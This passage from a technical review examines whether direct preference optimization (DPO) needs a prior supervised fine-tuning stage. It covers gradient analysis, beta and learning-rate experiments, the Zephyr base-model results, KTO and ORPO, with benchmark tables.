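Part of the decline is a side effect of doing SFT first. *From r to Q* (2024) considers a reference model that exactly matches the distribution of the chosen responses, which is what SFT on those responses aims for. The average of $\Delta_\theta(y_w)$ is then $-D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta]$, which can't be positive, so any movement away from the reference lowers the chosen responses' average log-probability. A base model has not been fitted to these responses, so their probability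 can still rise. A fall during DPO on a base model is therefore a worse sign than the same fall after SFT.

How the network turns scores into probabilities partly determines where the lost probability goes. A gradient step that lowers one token's probability also raises the scores of all the others in proportion to their current probabilities, so the most probable token gains the most. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) calls the result the squeezing effect and finds it stronger when the rejected response was already improbable, as is usually the case when other models wrote the pairs. Lowering the probability of such a response frees hardly any probability, so the most probable token takes it from everything else, including the chosen response. In a base model, the most probable continuation may well be another quiz question, so the effect could strengthen the habit that SFT would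 remove.

*Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO* (Feng, Qin et al., 2024) explains DPO's dependence on SFT differently. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the current-to-reference probability ratios of the chosen and rejected responses. The loss's derivative with respect to $x_1$ is $x_2/x_1$ times as large as its derivative with respect to $x_2$. Feng, Qin and colleagues argue that once $x_1$ exceeds $x_2$, DPO mainly teaches the model what to avoid, and that a poor SFT model starts in a region where this happens early. The paper contains no experiments, and the argument has two weaknesses. First, the asymmetry exists only for derivatives with respect to probabilities. The derivatives with respect to log-probabilities are equal in size because they share the weight $w$ in the gradient formula. Second, when the reference is a copy of the starting model, every pair starts at $x_1=x_2=1$,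 however good or bad the SFT was. The bad starting region appears in the paper's diagram because both reference probabilities are set to 1.

*3D-Properties* (Yan, Miao and colleagues, 2024) derives the same derivative ratio and supports it with a toy network that maps four prompts to ten possible responses. During DPO, the chosen responses first gained probability and then lost it, while responses that appeared in no pair gained probability. This supports the claim that long training can shift probability to unseen responses, but a network with ten possible outputs can't show how much would shift in a language model.

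### Text that both responses share

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and the DPO loss contains only the difference between two such sums. If both responses begin with the same words, the terms for those words are identical and cancel. For the pair "The sun." and "The moon.", the loss therefore does not directly train the model to make "The" more probable as the start of an answer. The probability of "The" can still change, since all tokens share the network's parameters, but no term in the loss controls that change. The chat template's markers belong to the prompt, so the loss contains no term for them either.

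After the point where two responses differ, their gradients no longer cancel exactly. Both responses end with a full stop and an end marker, but these follow "sun" in one response and "moon" in the other. The network does much the same computation in both contexts, so the two gradients for the end marker are probably very similar, and subtracting one from the other would leave little. If so, DPO can teach a base model to prefer "sun" to "moon" while hardly teaching it to stop.

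The same thing is visible in the optimum. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*, show that, whatever one assumes about raters, the model that minimizes the DPO loss satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta},$$

where $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the distributions of chosen and rejected responses in the dataset. The result assumes that the two are independent of each other. If some feature of the format is equally common on both sides and unrelated to the content, it drops out of the fraction, and the optimum has it about as often as the reference does.

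As a partial test, Yuan and colleagues proved a result for a simplified model in which the two responses differ in a single token. After one DPO step, the shared tokens before the difference keep their probability, and the differing token in the chosen response becomes more probable. The shared tokens after the difference become *less* probable in the chosen response if the model initially assigned them at least as high a probability there as in the rejected response. The researchers also trained GPT-2 small to label the sentiment of tweets, using responses that ranged from the single word "Positive" or "Negative" to that word inside a fixed sentence. The chosen response's log-probability rose only when the response was a single token, and it fell further when more identical words followed the label. The gradients of the two labels pointed in opposite directions, while those of some identical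 words were nearly parallel (cosine similarity close to 1).

*Unintentional Unalignment* (2024) finds a related danger in full-sized preference datasets. When the model represents the chosen and rejected responses very similarly, training can move probability from the chosen response to one with the opposite meaning. Training a model to refuse unsafe requests can then make it comply more often. Filtering out the most similar pairs prevented this.

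None of these experiments measured end markers or turn formats in a base model, so the claim that near-cancelling gradients keep a model from learning to stop is still untested. It is somewhat plausible, because Lin and colleagues found that base and chat models differ most in the first few tokens of an answer and in stylistic words, and two competent answers to the same question share many of those tokens. The transcripts that Tunstall and colleagues printed from DPO without SFT might show the predicted failure. A direct test would track the end marker's log-probability while running DPO on a base model, once with pairs in which both responses end properly and once with rejected responses that run on. If the explanation is right, the log-probability should rise clearly only in the second run.

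### Ways to loosen the limit

The most obvious remedy is a smaller $\beta$. If the reference favors the rejected response by 20 nats, reducing $\beta$ from 0.1 to 0.01 raises the loss at which the policy begins to rank the pair correctly from 0.127 to 0.598, and the gradient weight at that point from 0.12 to 0.45. *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Liu and Cohan, 2024) tested smaller values of $\beta$ on UltraFeedback with two models that had already been through SFT, Zephyr's Mistral 7B and Tülu 2 7B. The win rates below are length-controlled AlpacaEval 2 scores.

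| β | Mistral: pairs ranked correctly | Mistral: win rate | Tülu 2: pairs ranked correctly | Tülu 2: win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model, no DPO | 43.5% | 7.57 | 43.9% | 8.50 |
| 0.1 | 49.5% | 14.03 | 46.2% | 9.38 |
| 0.05 | 51.3% | 13.29 | 48.3% | 9.96 |
| 0.02 | 54.4% | 16.06 | 53.6% | 10.46 |
| 0.01 | 60.5% | 16.25 | 60.5% | 7.86 |
| 0.005 | 70.4% | 12.36 | 68.0% | degenerate output |

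A smaller $\beta$ always corrected more rankings. But as $\beta$ shrank, the win rate peaked and then dropped, and the peak came at a different $\beta$ for each model. This fits Lambert's remark that the best value depends on the model and the data. The first two rows show that at $\beta=0.1$ Mistral's win rate nearly doubled even though the model still ranked fewer than half of the pairs correctly, so DPO can improve what a model writes without fixing many rankings.

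Liu, Liu and Cohan found that as $\beta$ fell, a growing share of tokens had extreme changes in probability, which probably made the model unstable. Replacing the SFT model with a stronger reference model helped only when the reference was similar to the model being trained. Their experiments don't cover base models, for which the best $\beta$ may be quite different.

Higher learning rates are a second possible remedy, since larger steps could make up for a shrinking weight. Chen and colleagues' correction rate was low even though, for GPT-2 and Pythia, they searched learning rates from $5\times10^{-7}$ to $10^{-5}$ and values of $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10 and chose the best combination. For Llama 2 7B they tried only $10^{-7}$ and $10^{-6}$, at a single $\beta$ and for one epoch, so those results are weaker evidence against larger steps. They did not report how the number of corrected rankings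 varied with the learning rate. They did find that win rates fall once the parameters have moved far from the start, which suggests that larger steps would involve the same trade-off as a smaller $\beta$, at least after SFT.

The third remedy changes the data. Suppose the chosen responses stay fixed, perhaps because people or a stronger model wrote them, while the rejected ones are fresh samples from the model in training. Pan and colleagues prove that for small $\beta$ the gradient is then approximately

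$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}\approx\frac{\beta}{2}\,\nabla_\theta\Big(\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}+\frac{\beta}{2}\,D_{\text{KL}}[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}]\Big),$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}$ is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen responses. The reason is short. With a small $\beta$ the weight $w$ stays close to one half for every pair, so the chosen and rejected gradients can be averaged separately. The average of $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)$ over the model's own samples is zero, because the probabilities of all responses always add up to one. The rejected responses therefore cancel out on average, and imitation of the chosen ones is left, along with a weak pull towards the reference.

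This also removes the problem with shared text. A base model's own samples often run on or don't follow the format, so the chosen and rejected responses differ in those respects. The weight $w$ should also shrink more slowly, because as the model comes to resemble the chosen responses, its new samples gain probability relative to the reference too. The gap that determines $w$ therefore stays smaller than it would with fixed rejected responses.

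Pan and colleagues checked the theorem on the 8-billion-parameter SFT version of Tülu 3. They compared this form of DPO with further SFT on the same chosen responses and averaged the results over three runs.

| Data and method | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | IFEval | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting SFT model | 12.7 | 74.3 | 76.8 |
| UltraFeedback prompts, further SFT | 35.8 | 74.1 | 79.5 |
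| UltraFeedback prompts, DPO with sampled rejections | 37.6 | 74.5 | 79.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 prompts, further SFT | 18.7 | 71.5 | 78.7 |
| Open Assistant 2 prompts, DPO with sampled rejections | 19.0 | 71.8 | 78.6 |

The two methods performed almost equally well, with DPO slightly ahead on AlpacaEval. In other runs with fixed UltraFeedback pairs, the quality of the chosen responses also mattered most. When Pan and colleagues always used the worst response as the rejected one, improving the chosen response from low quality to the best available raised the AlpacaEval score from 25.8 to 36.5. When they always chose the best response, the score stayed between 33.6 and 36.5 whichever response they rejected. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025) likewise finds that the chosen half of the DPO loss accounts for most of a model's movement towards its targets,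 although the rejected half may help it generalize to other prompts.

The theorem suggests that DPO with freshly sampled rejected responses could replace a separate SFT stage, but it would do so by imitating the chosen responses, and it would need extra computation to generate samples throughout training. Pan and colleagues started from a model that could already follow the chat format. It is still unknown whether the near-equality with SFT holds when training starts from a base model, where the chosen responses are initially far less probable and the small-$\beta$ approximation is harder to justify.

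## Running DPO directly on a base model

The best-known evidence that DPO needs SFT comes from an experiment Tunstall and colleagues ran while developing Zephyr in 2023. They trained Mistral 7B in four ways and scored each version on MT-Bench and the original AlpacaEval, whose baseline is text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model.

| Training | Data | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO alone | One epoch of UltraFeedback pairs | 4.76 | 30.76% |
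| SFT alone | One epoch of UltraChat dialogues | 6.64 | 85.65% |
| SFT, then more SFT | UltraChat, then one epoch of the top-ranked UltraFeedback responses | 6.19 | 78.54% |
| SFT, then DPO | UltraChat, then one epoch of UltraFeedback pairs | 7.00 | 86.07% |

All four runs updated every parameter of the model. SFT used a peak learning rate of $2\times10^{-5}$ and batches of 512 sequences, each packed with up to 2,048 tokens of dialogue. DPO used a peak rate of $5\times10^{-7}$, batches of 32 pairs and $\beta=0.1$.

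DPO alone came last by a wide margin. Tunstall and colleagues write that adding DPO after SFT gave a large increase on both benchmarks, but the AlpacaEval score rose by only 0.42 points, with a standard error of about 1.2 on each score. They also write that more SFT on the top-ranked responses made no difference, but it lowered the AlpacaEval score by seven points, nearly four times the standard error of the difference. SFT on UltraChat accounts for practically all of the final model's AlpacaEval score.

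### A correct answer followed by empty markers

Tunstall and colleagues printed one conversation to show what had gone wrong. The MT-Bench question is what position you hold in a race after overtaking the second person, and where that person is now. The DPO-only model correctly answers that you are second and the other runner is third. It then outputs the markers that open system, user and assistant turns, with no text between them, and repeats this sequence until the excerpt ends.

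The model trained with SFT and then DPO gives the same two sentences, word for word, and stops. The follow-up question changes "second person" to "last person", which is a trick because nobody can be behind the last runner. Both models miss the trick, and the DPO-only model prints the empty markers again. In this example, the two models differ in whether they stop, but they show almost the same knowledge of races.

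If this conversation is typical, text after the answer could account for much of the low score. GPT-4 grades the whole output, and in a two-turn test the first output normally becomes part of the prompt for the second question, so stray role markers can lower both grades. Tunstall and colleagues did not report cutting every output at the first role marker and grading it again, which would have shown how much of the gap was due to the model's failure to stop.

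The conversation is consistent with the prediction that DPO hardly trains the end marker when both responses in a pair end properly. It is equally consistent with a simpler explanation, that training barely changed the model. A base model tends to continue patterns in its prompt, and the prompt contains role markers. Comparing the end marker's log-probability before and after training would help distinguish the two explanations.

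### Whether the Zephyr experiment shows that SFT is required

The claim that models "are not able to learn at all" without SFT needs a comparison with the untrained base model, which the table doesn't include. The score of 4.76 could be higher or lower than Mistral 7B's score under the same template before training. Zhao and colleagues got 6.67 on MT-Bench from base Mistral 7B with three examples in the prompt and no training. They may have used a different release of the model, but the gap is large enough to suggest that the DPO-only run left much of the base model's ability unused.

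The DPO-only model also never saw the roughly 200,000 UltraChat dialogues, which are multi-turn, like MT-Bench. A fairer test would have been to run SFT on the base model with the chosen UltraFeedback responses, then run DPO on the same pairs. The third row of the table isn't that test, because its model had already been trained on UltraChat.

The SFT run's learning rate was 40 times the DPO run's, but the DPO run took more steps. With 64,000 pairs in batches of 32, it took about 2,000 steps, while the SFT run took about 390 if each packed sequence held one dialogue. Both runs used AdamW, which typically changes a parameter by no more than about the learning rate at each step, and both learning rate schedules average half of their peak. On these assumptions, the SFT run could move a parameter about eight times as far as the DPO run.

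A learning rate of $5\times10^{-7}$ is normal for DPO after SFT, where the model needs only refinement. There is no reason to expect it to suit a base model that must also learn a chat template, and Tunstall and colleagues report no search over learning rates for that run. Unequal training is also a problem in *Improving LLM Safety and Helpfulness using SFT and DPO* (2025), where the small model OPT-350M had two epochs of SFT but only one of DPO, with LoRA, because GPU memory was limited.

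The experiment suggests that applying a standard DPO recipe to the base Mistral 7B, with no other changes, will produce a poor chat model. The Zephyr table doesn't show whether a recipe designed for a base model would also fail.

### The same test without extra dialogues

Ethayarajh and colleagues used a subset of the chosen responses in their preference data as SFT targets, so a model that went through SFT before DPO saw no text that the DPO-only model lacked. They trained Pythia models with 1.4 to 12 billion parameters and the first Llama models with 7, 13 and 30 billion. The preference data combined Anthropic's dialogues with two other public sets, OpenAssistant and SHP. GPT-4 then compared each model's answers to held-out prompts with the SFT targets for those prompts, judging helpfulness, harmlessness and conciseness.

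At 13 and 30 billion parameters, DPO alone still did worse than DPO after SFT. KTO was the only method tested that did about as well without SFT as with it. KTO alone also beat DPO alone on all three Llama models, and the difference was significant at 7 and 30 billion parameters. The two methods did not differ significantly on the Pythia models, and Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that a model needs a minimum capacity before the choice between them matters.

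Without SFT, the DPO models tended to ramble and invent whole conversations, and their responses became much longer. Zephyr's transcript shows a milder version of the same failure, with turn markers but no invented turns between them. Conciseness was one of the judging criteria, so the extra length probably lowered the win rate directly, in addition to any loss in answer quality.

SFT doesn't reliably stop a model from inventing user turns. Ethayarajh and colleagues also printed Llama 30B's answer, after both SFT and DPO, to a request for programmes like *Breaking Bad*. The model gives a recommendation with the titles replaced by asterisks, then writes further questions from the user and answers them. Invented turns in a model's output therefore don't prove that its developers skipped SFT.

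The low learning rate can't fully explain the failure. Ethayarajh and colleagues used the default DPO rate for every method in this comparison, and at that rate KTO kept response lengths roughly constant without SFT. A higher rate might still have helped DPO.

The second is the near-cancellation of gradients for text that both responses share. At the very first step, KTO's average gradient on a balanced set is

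$$-\frac{\beta}{4}\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big],$$

which is exactly half of DPO's. Both losses therefore start in the same direction, and the end markers cancel to the same degree. The difference between the methods must develop later. One candidate is that the DPO loss doesn't change when both responses lose log-probability by the same amount, whereas KTO scores each response separately, so a desirable response that becomes less probable raises its own loss. If that is right, the chosen responses' log-probability should fall during a DPO-only run that ends in rambling. Ethayarajh and colleagues did not report this measurement.

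### Weak and strong starting models

*A Deep Dive into the Trade-Offs of Parameter-Efficient Preference Alignment Techniques* (Thakkar et al., 2024) compared SFT and DPO on two base models, LLaMA-1 7B and Mistral 7B, and on chat models made from them, Vicuna v1.3 and Mistral 7B Instruct. The preference data came from Anthropic's dialogues and from BeaverTails, a safety dataset with longer and more informative answers. Each run lasted 700 steps with 16 examples per step, and the team ran every experiment with five seeds.

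They trained with LoRA and with QLoRA, a version that stores the model at lower precision. The learning rates were $2\times10^{-4}$ for SFT and $5\times10^{-5}$ for DPO. LoRA usually uses higher learning rates than full training, so the DPO rate isn't directly comparable to Zephyr's. But it was only four times lower than the SFT rate, and the team had searched over LoRA settings for each method.

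The table gives win rates against GPT-4 on AlpacaEval after QLoRA training on the helpfulness half of each dataset.

| Starting model | BeaverTails, SFT | BeaverTails, DPO | Anthropic, SFT | Anthropic, DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-1 7B, base | 4.0% | 2.9% | 0.4% | 2.2% |
| Mistral 7B, base | 7.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% | 3.1% |
| Vicuna v1.3 | 8.8% | 11.9% | 3.7% | 8.6% |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 8.1% | 15.3% | 2.5% | 8.9% |

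On BeaverTails, SFT did better on the base models and DPO on the chat models, which is the pattern Thakkar and colleagues emphasize. LoRA gave the same ordering, with 8.9% for SFT and 6.0% for DPO on base Mistral. They conclude that developers should run SFT first and DPO second.

On Anthropic's data, though, DPO did better than SFT on all four starting models, including both base models. The advantage on base Mistral is small and all the base-model scores are low, so this is hardly a success for DPO alone. But it does show that which method does better depends on the data. SFT can only be as good as the responses it imitates, and BeaverTails has better responses than Anthropic's data. If the chosen responses are poor demonstrations, DPO alone may beat SFT alone even on a weak model.

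Some DPO runs damaged the base model. Thakkar and colleagues used DPO to train base Mistral 7B on the harmlessness half of Anthropic's data, where many of the preferred responses are refusals. The model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, fell from 0.395 to 0.149. SFT on the same data left the base model at 0.402. Starting from a chat model also prevented the large drop, as DPO lowered Mistral Instruct's score only from 0.385 to 0.378. So did using better data, as base Mistral scored 0.402 after DPO on the harmlessness half of BeaverTails.

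Toxicity scores followed a different pattern. A classifier scored the models' continuations of 1,000 especially toxic prompts, with higher scores for less toxic text. Base Mistral scored 1.3 before DPO, −9.4 after DPO on helpfulness pairs from BeaverTails, and 3.2 after DPO on Anthropic's helpfulness pairs. Thakkar and colleagues suggest that a base model can't represent the reward well enough for DPO to work. But LLaMA-1, the weaker of the two base models, scored 2.1 after DPO on the same BeaverTails pairs, which is hard to explain that way. Mistral's drop seems more likely to come from something specific to Mistral and this dataset than from a general lack of ability.

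The experiments also did not test the recommended sequence in a controlled way. Other developers had trained Vicuna and Mistral Instruct on far more data than the 11,200 examples used in each of these runs, so the gap between the base and chat rows reflects all of that earlier training. The comparisons within a row are more informative. They suggest that DPO makes better use of preference data when the model can already hold a conversation, but they do not show that the model must go through SFT first.

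### Two comparisons from 2026

*An Empirical Study of SFT-DPO Interaction and Parameterization in Small Language Models* (Feng and Yang, 2026) reports a case where DPO alone nearly matched SFT. Feng and Yang trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on about 283,000 pairs of Quora questions to decide whether the two questions in a pair have the same meaning. For DPO, the correct label was the chosen response and the wrong label was the rejected one.

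| Training | Epochs at the best checkpoint | Accuracy | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT alone | 9 | 89.87% | 89.21 |
| DPO alone | 7 | 89.46% | 88.83 |
| Early SFT, then DPO | 3 + 9 | 89.77% | 89.12 |
| Longer SFT, then DPO | 9 + 5 | 90.05% | 89.43 |

The scores differ by less than 0.6 percentage points. Feng and Yang ran each setting once and chose the best checkpoint on the same development set they used for the scores, so the ranking means little. The best result also came after 14 epochs in total, compared with nine for SFT alone. They had tuned DPO's learning rate and $\beta$ on a model already trained with SFT, which may have slightly disadvantaged the DPO-only run.

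The near-tie has a simple explanation, which Feng and Yang point towards when they note how closely the preference signal resembles the supervised one. Their model doesn't write an answer. A small added layer gives a score to each of two labels. If $d$ is the log-probability of the correct label minus that of the wrong one, the correct label has probability $\sigma(d)$, because the two probabilities add up to one. The DPO loss that they print has no reference model, so the two losses are

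$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}=-\log\sigma(d),\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta d).$$

In this task, "DPO without SFT" is almost the same as SFT with scores rescaled by the factor $\beta$, which was 0.2. Any probability the correct label gains must come from the wrong label, because there is no third response. The model also doesn't have to learn a template or produce an end marker, so the result doesn't show whether DPO can turn a base model into a chat model.

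Feng and Yang also had GPT-2 continue Shakespeare's sonnets. This would have been a better test because the model had to generate text, but they ran DPO only after SFT. DPO raised chrF, a measure of overlap with the original text, by at most 0.28 points, which is about how much the SFT model's scores varied between random seeds.

Feng and Pilanci (2026) tested larger models in *Convex Optimization for Alignment and Preference Learning on a Single GPU*. They compared SFT, DPO and ORPO with their own method, COALA, which freezes the language model and trains a small network that helps choose among its next tokens. They used six models, from DistilGPT-2 with 82 million parameters to Llama 3.1 with 8 billion, and averaged three runs per setting. They write that DPO alone often fails to surpass a large SFT model and needs an SFT start to work well.

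Feng and Pilanci's published scores don't test that statement. They say the preference-trained models in their benchmark results started from SFT models, and they label no scores as DPO without SFT. The two benchmarks also gave conflicting results on the effect of DPO. On length-controlled AlpacaEval 2, DPO beat SFT in all nine combinations of three larger models and three datasets, for example by 18.9% to 7.4% for Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback. On MT-Bench, the same combination scored 3.9 after DPO and 5.0 after SFT. The MT-Bench scores are averages over only twenty questions, which may explain some of the conflict.

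The appendix contains sample answers from Llama 3.1 8B "without SFT fine-tuning". When asked what glucose does in the body, the DPO model gives a clear, numbered explanation. When given the opening of a film review to continue, it instead congratulates the reader on having been moved by *The Lion King*. Feng and Pilanci capped all answers at the same number of tokens, and both of these break off at the cap, so they can't show whether the model would have stopped by itself. The same set includes a sample from an SFT model, which makes its training history hard to interpret. That model finishes its glucose answer and starts to write the student's next question.

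Neither 2026 comparison changes the overall evidence much. The clear failures of DPO alone were with Pythia, the first Llama models and Mistral 7B, all released in 2023. Many newer base models were pretrained on large amounts of instruction data, and the Llama 3.1 samples weakly suggest that some may do better. A controlled test on such a model would need to use the same preference pairs with and without SFT, tune the learning rate separately for each starting point, and score the untouched base model.

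### Signs of a failed run

A team that runs DPO on a base model can usually catch a failure well before the final benchmark by saving several checkpoints, sampling from each with the same held-out prompts, and comparing the outputs with the base model's own answers. The remedies below follow from the experiments and the mathematics, but nobody has tested them against each other on one base model.

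| Sign | What to check next | Remedy to try first |
|---|---|---|
| A good answer, then role markers or an invented user turn | The score after cutting each output at the first marker | A short SFT run, or rejected responses that run on past their end |
| Outputs grow longer from checkpoint to checkpoint | The share that reaches the length limit, and the length gap between chosen and rejected responses | Pairs of similar length, then SFT if the growth continues |
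| Outputs look like the base model's and the loss stays near 0.693 | Whether the loss falls on a few hundred pairs at a higher learning rate | A learning-rate search on the base model |
| The loss falls, but so does the log-probability of the chosen responses | The per-token log-probability, with the end marker separate | SFT on the chosen responses, or a supervised term in the loss |
| Reasoning scores fall sharply | Whether the outputs are refusals, broken formats or wrong answers | Better pairs or a lower learning rate, then a chat model as the starting point |

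The check in the first row takes little effort and distinguishes two problems. If the scores recover once the extra text is removed, the model can already answer and mainly needs to learn when to stop. As a stopgap, many serving programs can end an output at a chosen string. If the scores stay low, the answers themselves are poor, and brief training on formatting is unlikely to be enough.

The team should rule out a bug before changing the method. The end marker has to be present in both responses after truncation, and the generation code has to stop when it appears. Some training code accidentally ignores the end marker because the same token is also used for padding. A model trained that way will keep generating past the end of its answer, whichever loss the team uses.

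High accuracy on the training pairs is not by itself a sign of a problem. Zephyr's DPO runs reached nearly perfect training accuracy after one epoch, but further training still improved the model's scores on both chat benchmarks.

If the learning-rate search doesn't help, adding SFT takes relatively little extra computation. Thakkar and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for SFT on BeaverTails and 60 for DPO on the same GPU. For Llama 3.1 8B, Feng and Pilanci measured 3.6 times as much computation for DPO as for SFT. At these ratios, SFT adds between a quarter and a third to the time or computation of the DPO run, so a team that has usable chosen responses can reasonably run it as a control.

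## Methods that drop the separate supervised stage

A base model trained directly with DPO can often answer a question but fails to stop afterwards, and the DPO loss does little to correct this. Several methods change the loss instead of adding a stage. ORPO (Odds Ratio Preference Optimization) and ASFT (Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning) add the SFT loss on the chosen responses to a preference term, which combines supervised fine-tuning and preference optimization in one run. KTO (Kahneman-Tversky Optimization) adds no supervised term and scores each response separately instead of comparing two.

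### How ORPO combines imitation with preference

In *ORPO*, Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024) used plain SFT to train OPT-350M, a small base model, on only the chosen responses in Anthropic's dialogues. The rejected responses also became more probable, although the model never trained on them. SFT had taught the model the general form of replies in these dialogues, which the rejected responses share. ORPO therefore keeps the SFT loss and adds a small penalty on the rejected response.

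The loss uses the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities, and the odds that follow from it. For a response of $T$ tokens,

$$\bar p(y)=\exp\Big(\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big),\qquad \text{odds}(y)=\frac{\bar p(y)}{1-\bar p(y)}.$$

Dividing by $T$ stops a long response from scoring lower merely because it is long. It also keeps the odds distinct from the probability. A 200-token answer whose tokens each have probability 0.3 has a total probability of about $e^{-241}$, which is so small that the odds are practically equal to it. After normalization, the probability is 0.3 and the odds are 0.43.

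For one preference pair, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\log\bar p(y_w)\;-\;\lambda\,\log\sigma\big(\log\text{odds}(y_w)-\log\text{odds}(y_l)\big).$$

The supervised term is the ordinary SFT loss on the chosen response, divided by the number of tokens in that response. The preference term falls as the chosen response's odds rise relative to the rejected one's, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss uses no reference model. The table gives a worked example for a pair with normalized probabilities of 0.30 (chosen) and 0.25 (rejected) and $\lambda=0.1$.

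| Quantity | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised term | −log 0.30 | 1.204 |
| Odds of the chosen response | 0.30 / 0.70 | 0.429 |
| Odds of the rejected response | 0.25 / 0.75 | 0.333 |
| Preference term before weighting | −log σ(log 1.286) = −log 0.5625 | 0.575 |
| Preference term after weighting | 0.1 × 0.575 | 0.058 |

The supervised term makes up 95% of the total. The gradient is similarly lopsided. If $\delta$ is one minus the 0.5625 in the table, the gradient is

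$$\nabla_\theta\mathcal{L}_{\text{ORPO}}=-\Big[1+\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar p(y_w)}\Big]\nabla_\theta\log\bar p(y_w)+\frac{\lambda\delta}{1-\bar p(y_l)}\,\nabla_\theta\log\bar p(y_l).$$

With these numbers, the coefficients are 1.06 for the chosen response and 0.058 for the rejected one, a ratio of about 18 to 1. In DPO the two coefficients are always equal, so the gradients for text that both responses share can nearly cancel. ORPO keeps most of the gradient on shared text, so the opening words, layout and end marker of the chosen response are trained almost as strongly as in plain SFT.

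The factor $1/(1-\bar p)$ in ORPO's gradient grows with the probability of a response, from 1.1 at $\bar p=0.1$ to 2.5 at $\bar p=0.6$. Hong and colleagues write instead that it amplifies the gradient when a response is improbable, and they use this to explain ORPO's fast adaptation. If ORPO adapts a base model quickly, the supervised term is the more likely reason.

Hong and colleagues chose odds because a ratio of probabilities lowered the rejected response's probability too much. For the pair above, the log-odds differ by 0.251 but the log-probabilities by only 0.182, so a loss based on probabilities reaches the same value only when the responses are further apart. In their test on UltraFeedback, the probability version quickly pushed the rejected responses' average log-probability below −4. The odds version did so only after the model had begun to overfit.

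The weight $\lambda$ also changes what the model learns. On Mistral 7B with $\lambda=0.1$, the chosen responses became more probable, but the rejected ones did not become less probable. At 0.5, the chosen responses became more probable and the rejected ones less probable. At 1.0, both became less probable while the gap between them widened, as often happens in DPO. Raising the weight from 0.1 to 1.0 lowered MT-Bench scores in mathematics, reasoning and extraction, but raised them in role-play, humanities and STEM questions.

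### ORPO's first results and their baselines

Hong and colleagues trained three base models on UltraFeedback alone and compared them with published chat models and a few baselines of their own. The AlpacaEval 2 scores are based on comparisons with GPT-4's answers and are not corrected for length.

| Model | AlpacaEval | AlpacaEval 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7B), SFT | 48.37% | 0.11% |
| Phi-2, SFT then DPO | 50.63% | 0.78% |
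| Phi-2, ORPO | 71.80% | 6.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 7B, from Meta | 71.34% | 4.96% |
| Llama 2 Chat 13B, from Meta | 81.09% | 7.70% |
| Llama 2 7B, ORPO | 81.26% | 9.44% |
| Zephyr β, from Hugging Face | 90.60% | 10.99% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO | 87.92% | 11.33% |
| Mistral 7B, ORPO on a cleaned UltraFeedback | 91.41% | 12.20% |

The Mistral rows are the most informative for a team without extra demonstrations. Zephyr β starts from the same base model but went through SFT on UltraChat before DPO. ORPO roughly matched it with one epoch on the preference data. The standard errors are about one point, so the small leads over Zephyr are little evidence that ORPO is better. The ORPO models scored 7.23 and 7.32 on the multi-turn benchmark MT-Bench, although UltraFeedback contains no multi-turn dialogues.

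The gap between ORPO and DPO alone is much larger. Tunstall and colleagues trained base Mistral 7B with DPO for one epoch on UltraFeedback pairs, and it scored 30.76% on AlpacaEval, compared with 87.92% for ORPO. Neither run had a separate SFT stage or used UltraChat dialogues. ORPO's loss includes a supervised term, but its peak learning rate of $8\times10^{-6}$ was also 16 times that of the DPO run, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the loss. The ORPO result does show that a single run on preference pairs can turn base Mistral 7B into a competent chat model.

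The evidence that ORPO beats a two-stage pipeline is weaker. Hong and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B with one epoch of SFT and three of DPO, and report that both the SFT and DPO models produced outputs that could not be scored. They take this as evidence that ORPO can learn from limited data. A faulty run seems more likely, since SFT on some 60,000 competent answers should at least produce readable text. They also measure how varied the DPO model's answers to 160 prompts are, so that model evidently produced some text.

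The Phi-2 baselines are doubtful too. An AlpacaEval 2 score of 0.11% is about one win in 805 prompts. The SFT run lasted one epoch, while the ORPO run could last up to ten, with the checkpoint chosen by validation loss. A fairer control would have trained SFT on the chosen responses for the same number of epochs and selected the checkpoint the same way. Without that control, some of ORPO's 21-point lead over SFT then DPO on AlpacaEval could come from longer training on the chosen responses rather than from its penalty.

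Hong and colleagues made a more even comparison on three small OPT models, using a separately trained reward model to pick the better of two answers. Against SFT followed by DPO, ORPO won 48.8%, 50.5% and 57.8% of comparisons on UltraFeedback as the models grew from 125 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and 41.7%, 49.4% and 70.9% on Anthropic's dialogues. They sampled at temperature 1.0, which probably favours ORPO. Their diversity test on Phi-2 and Llama 2 suggests that ORPO models concentrate probability on fewer answers, and random sampling does less harm to the answers of such models.

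### One run against two on the same data

Gorbatovski and colleagues ran the controlled comparison that the ORPO paper lacks. Every run started from base Llama 3.1 8B and used only UltraFeedback, with the chosen responses as the SFT data. Single-stage runs lasted one or two epochs, and two-stage pipelines had one epoch of each stage. They tried three learning rates for each kind of start and four values of $\lambda$ for the single-stage runs. Arena-Hard, the second benchmark, has 500 difficult prompts and is scored by win rate against an older GPT-4.

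| First stage | Final or only stage | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | SFT | 6.7 | 3.5 |
| None | ORPO, full loss | 14.8 | 8.4 |
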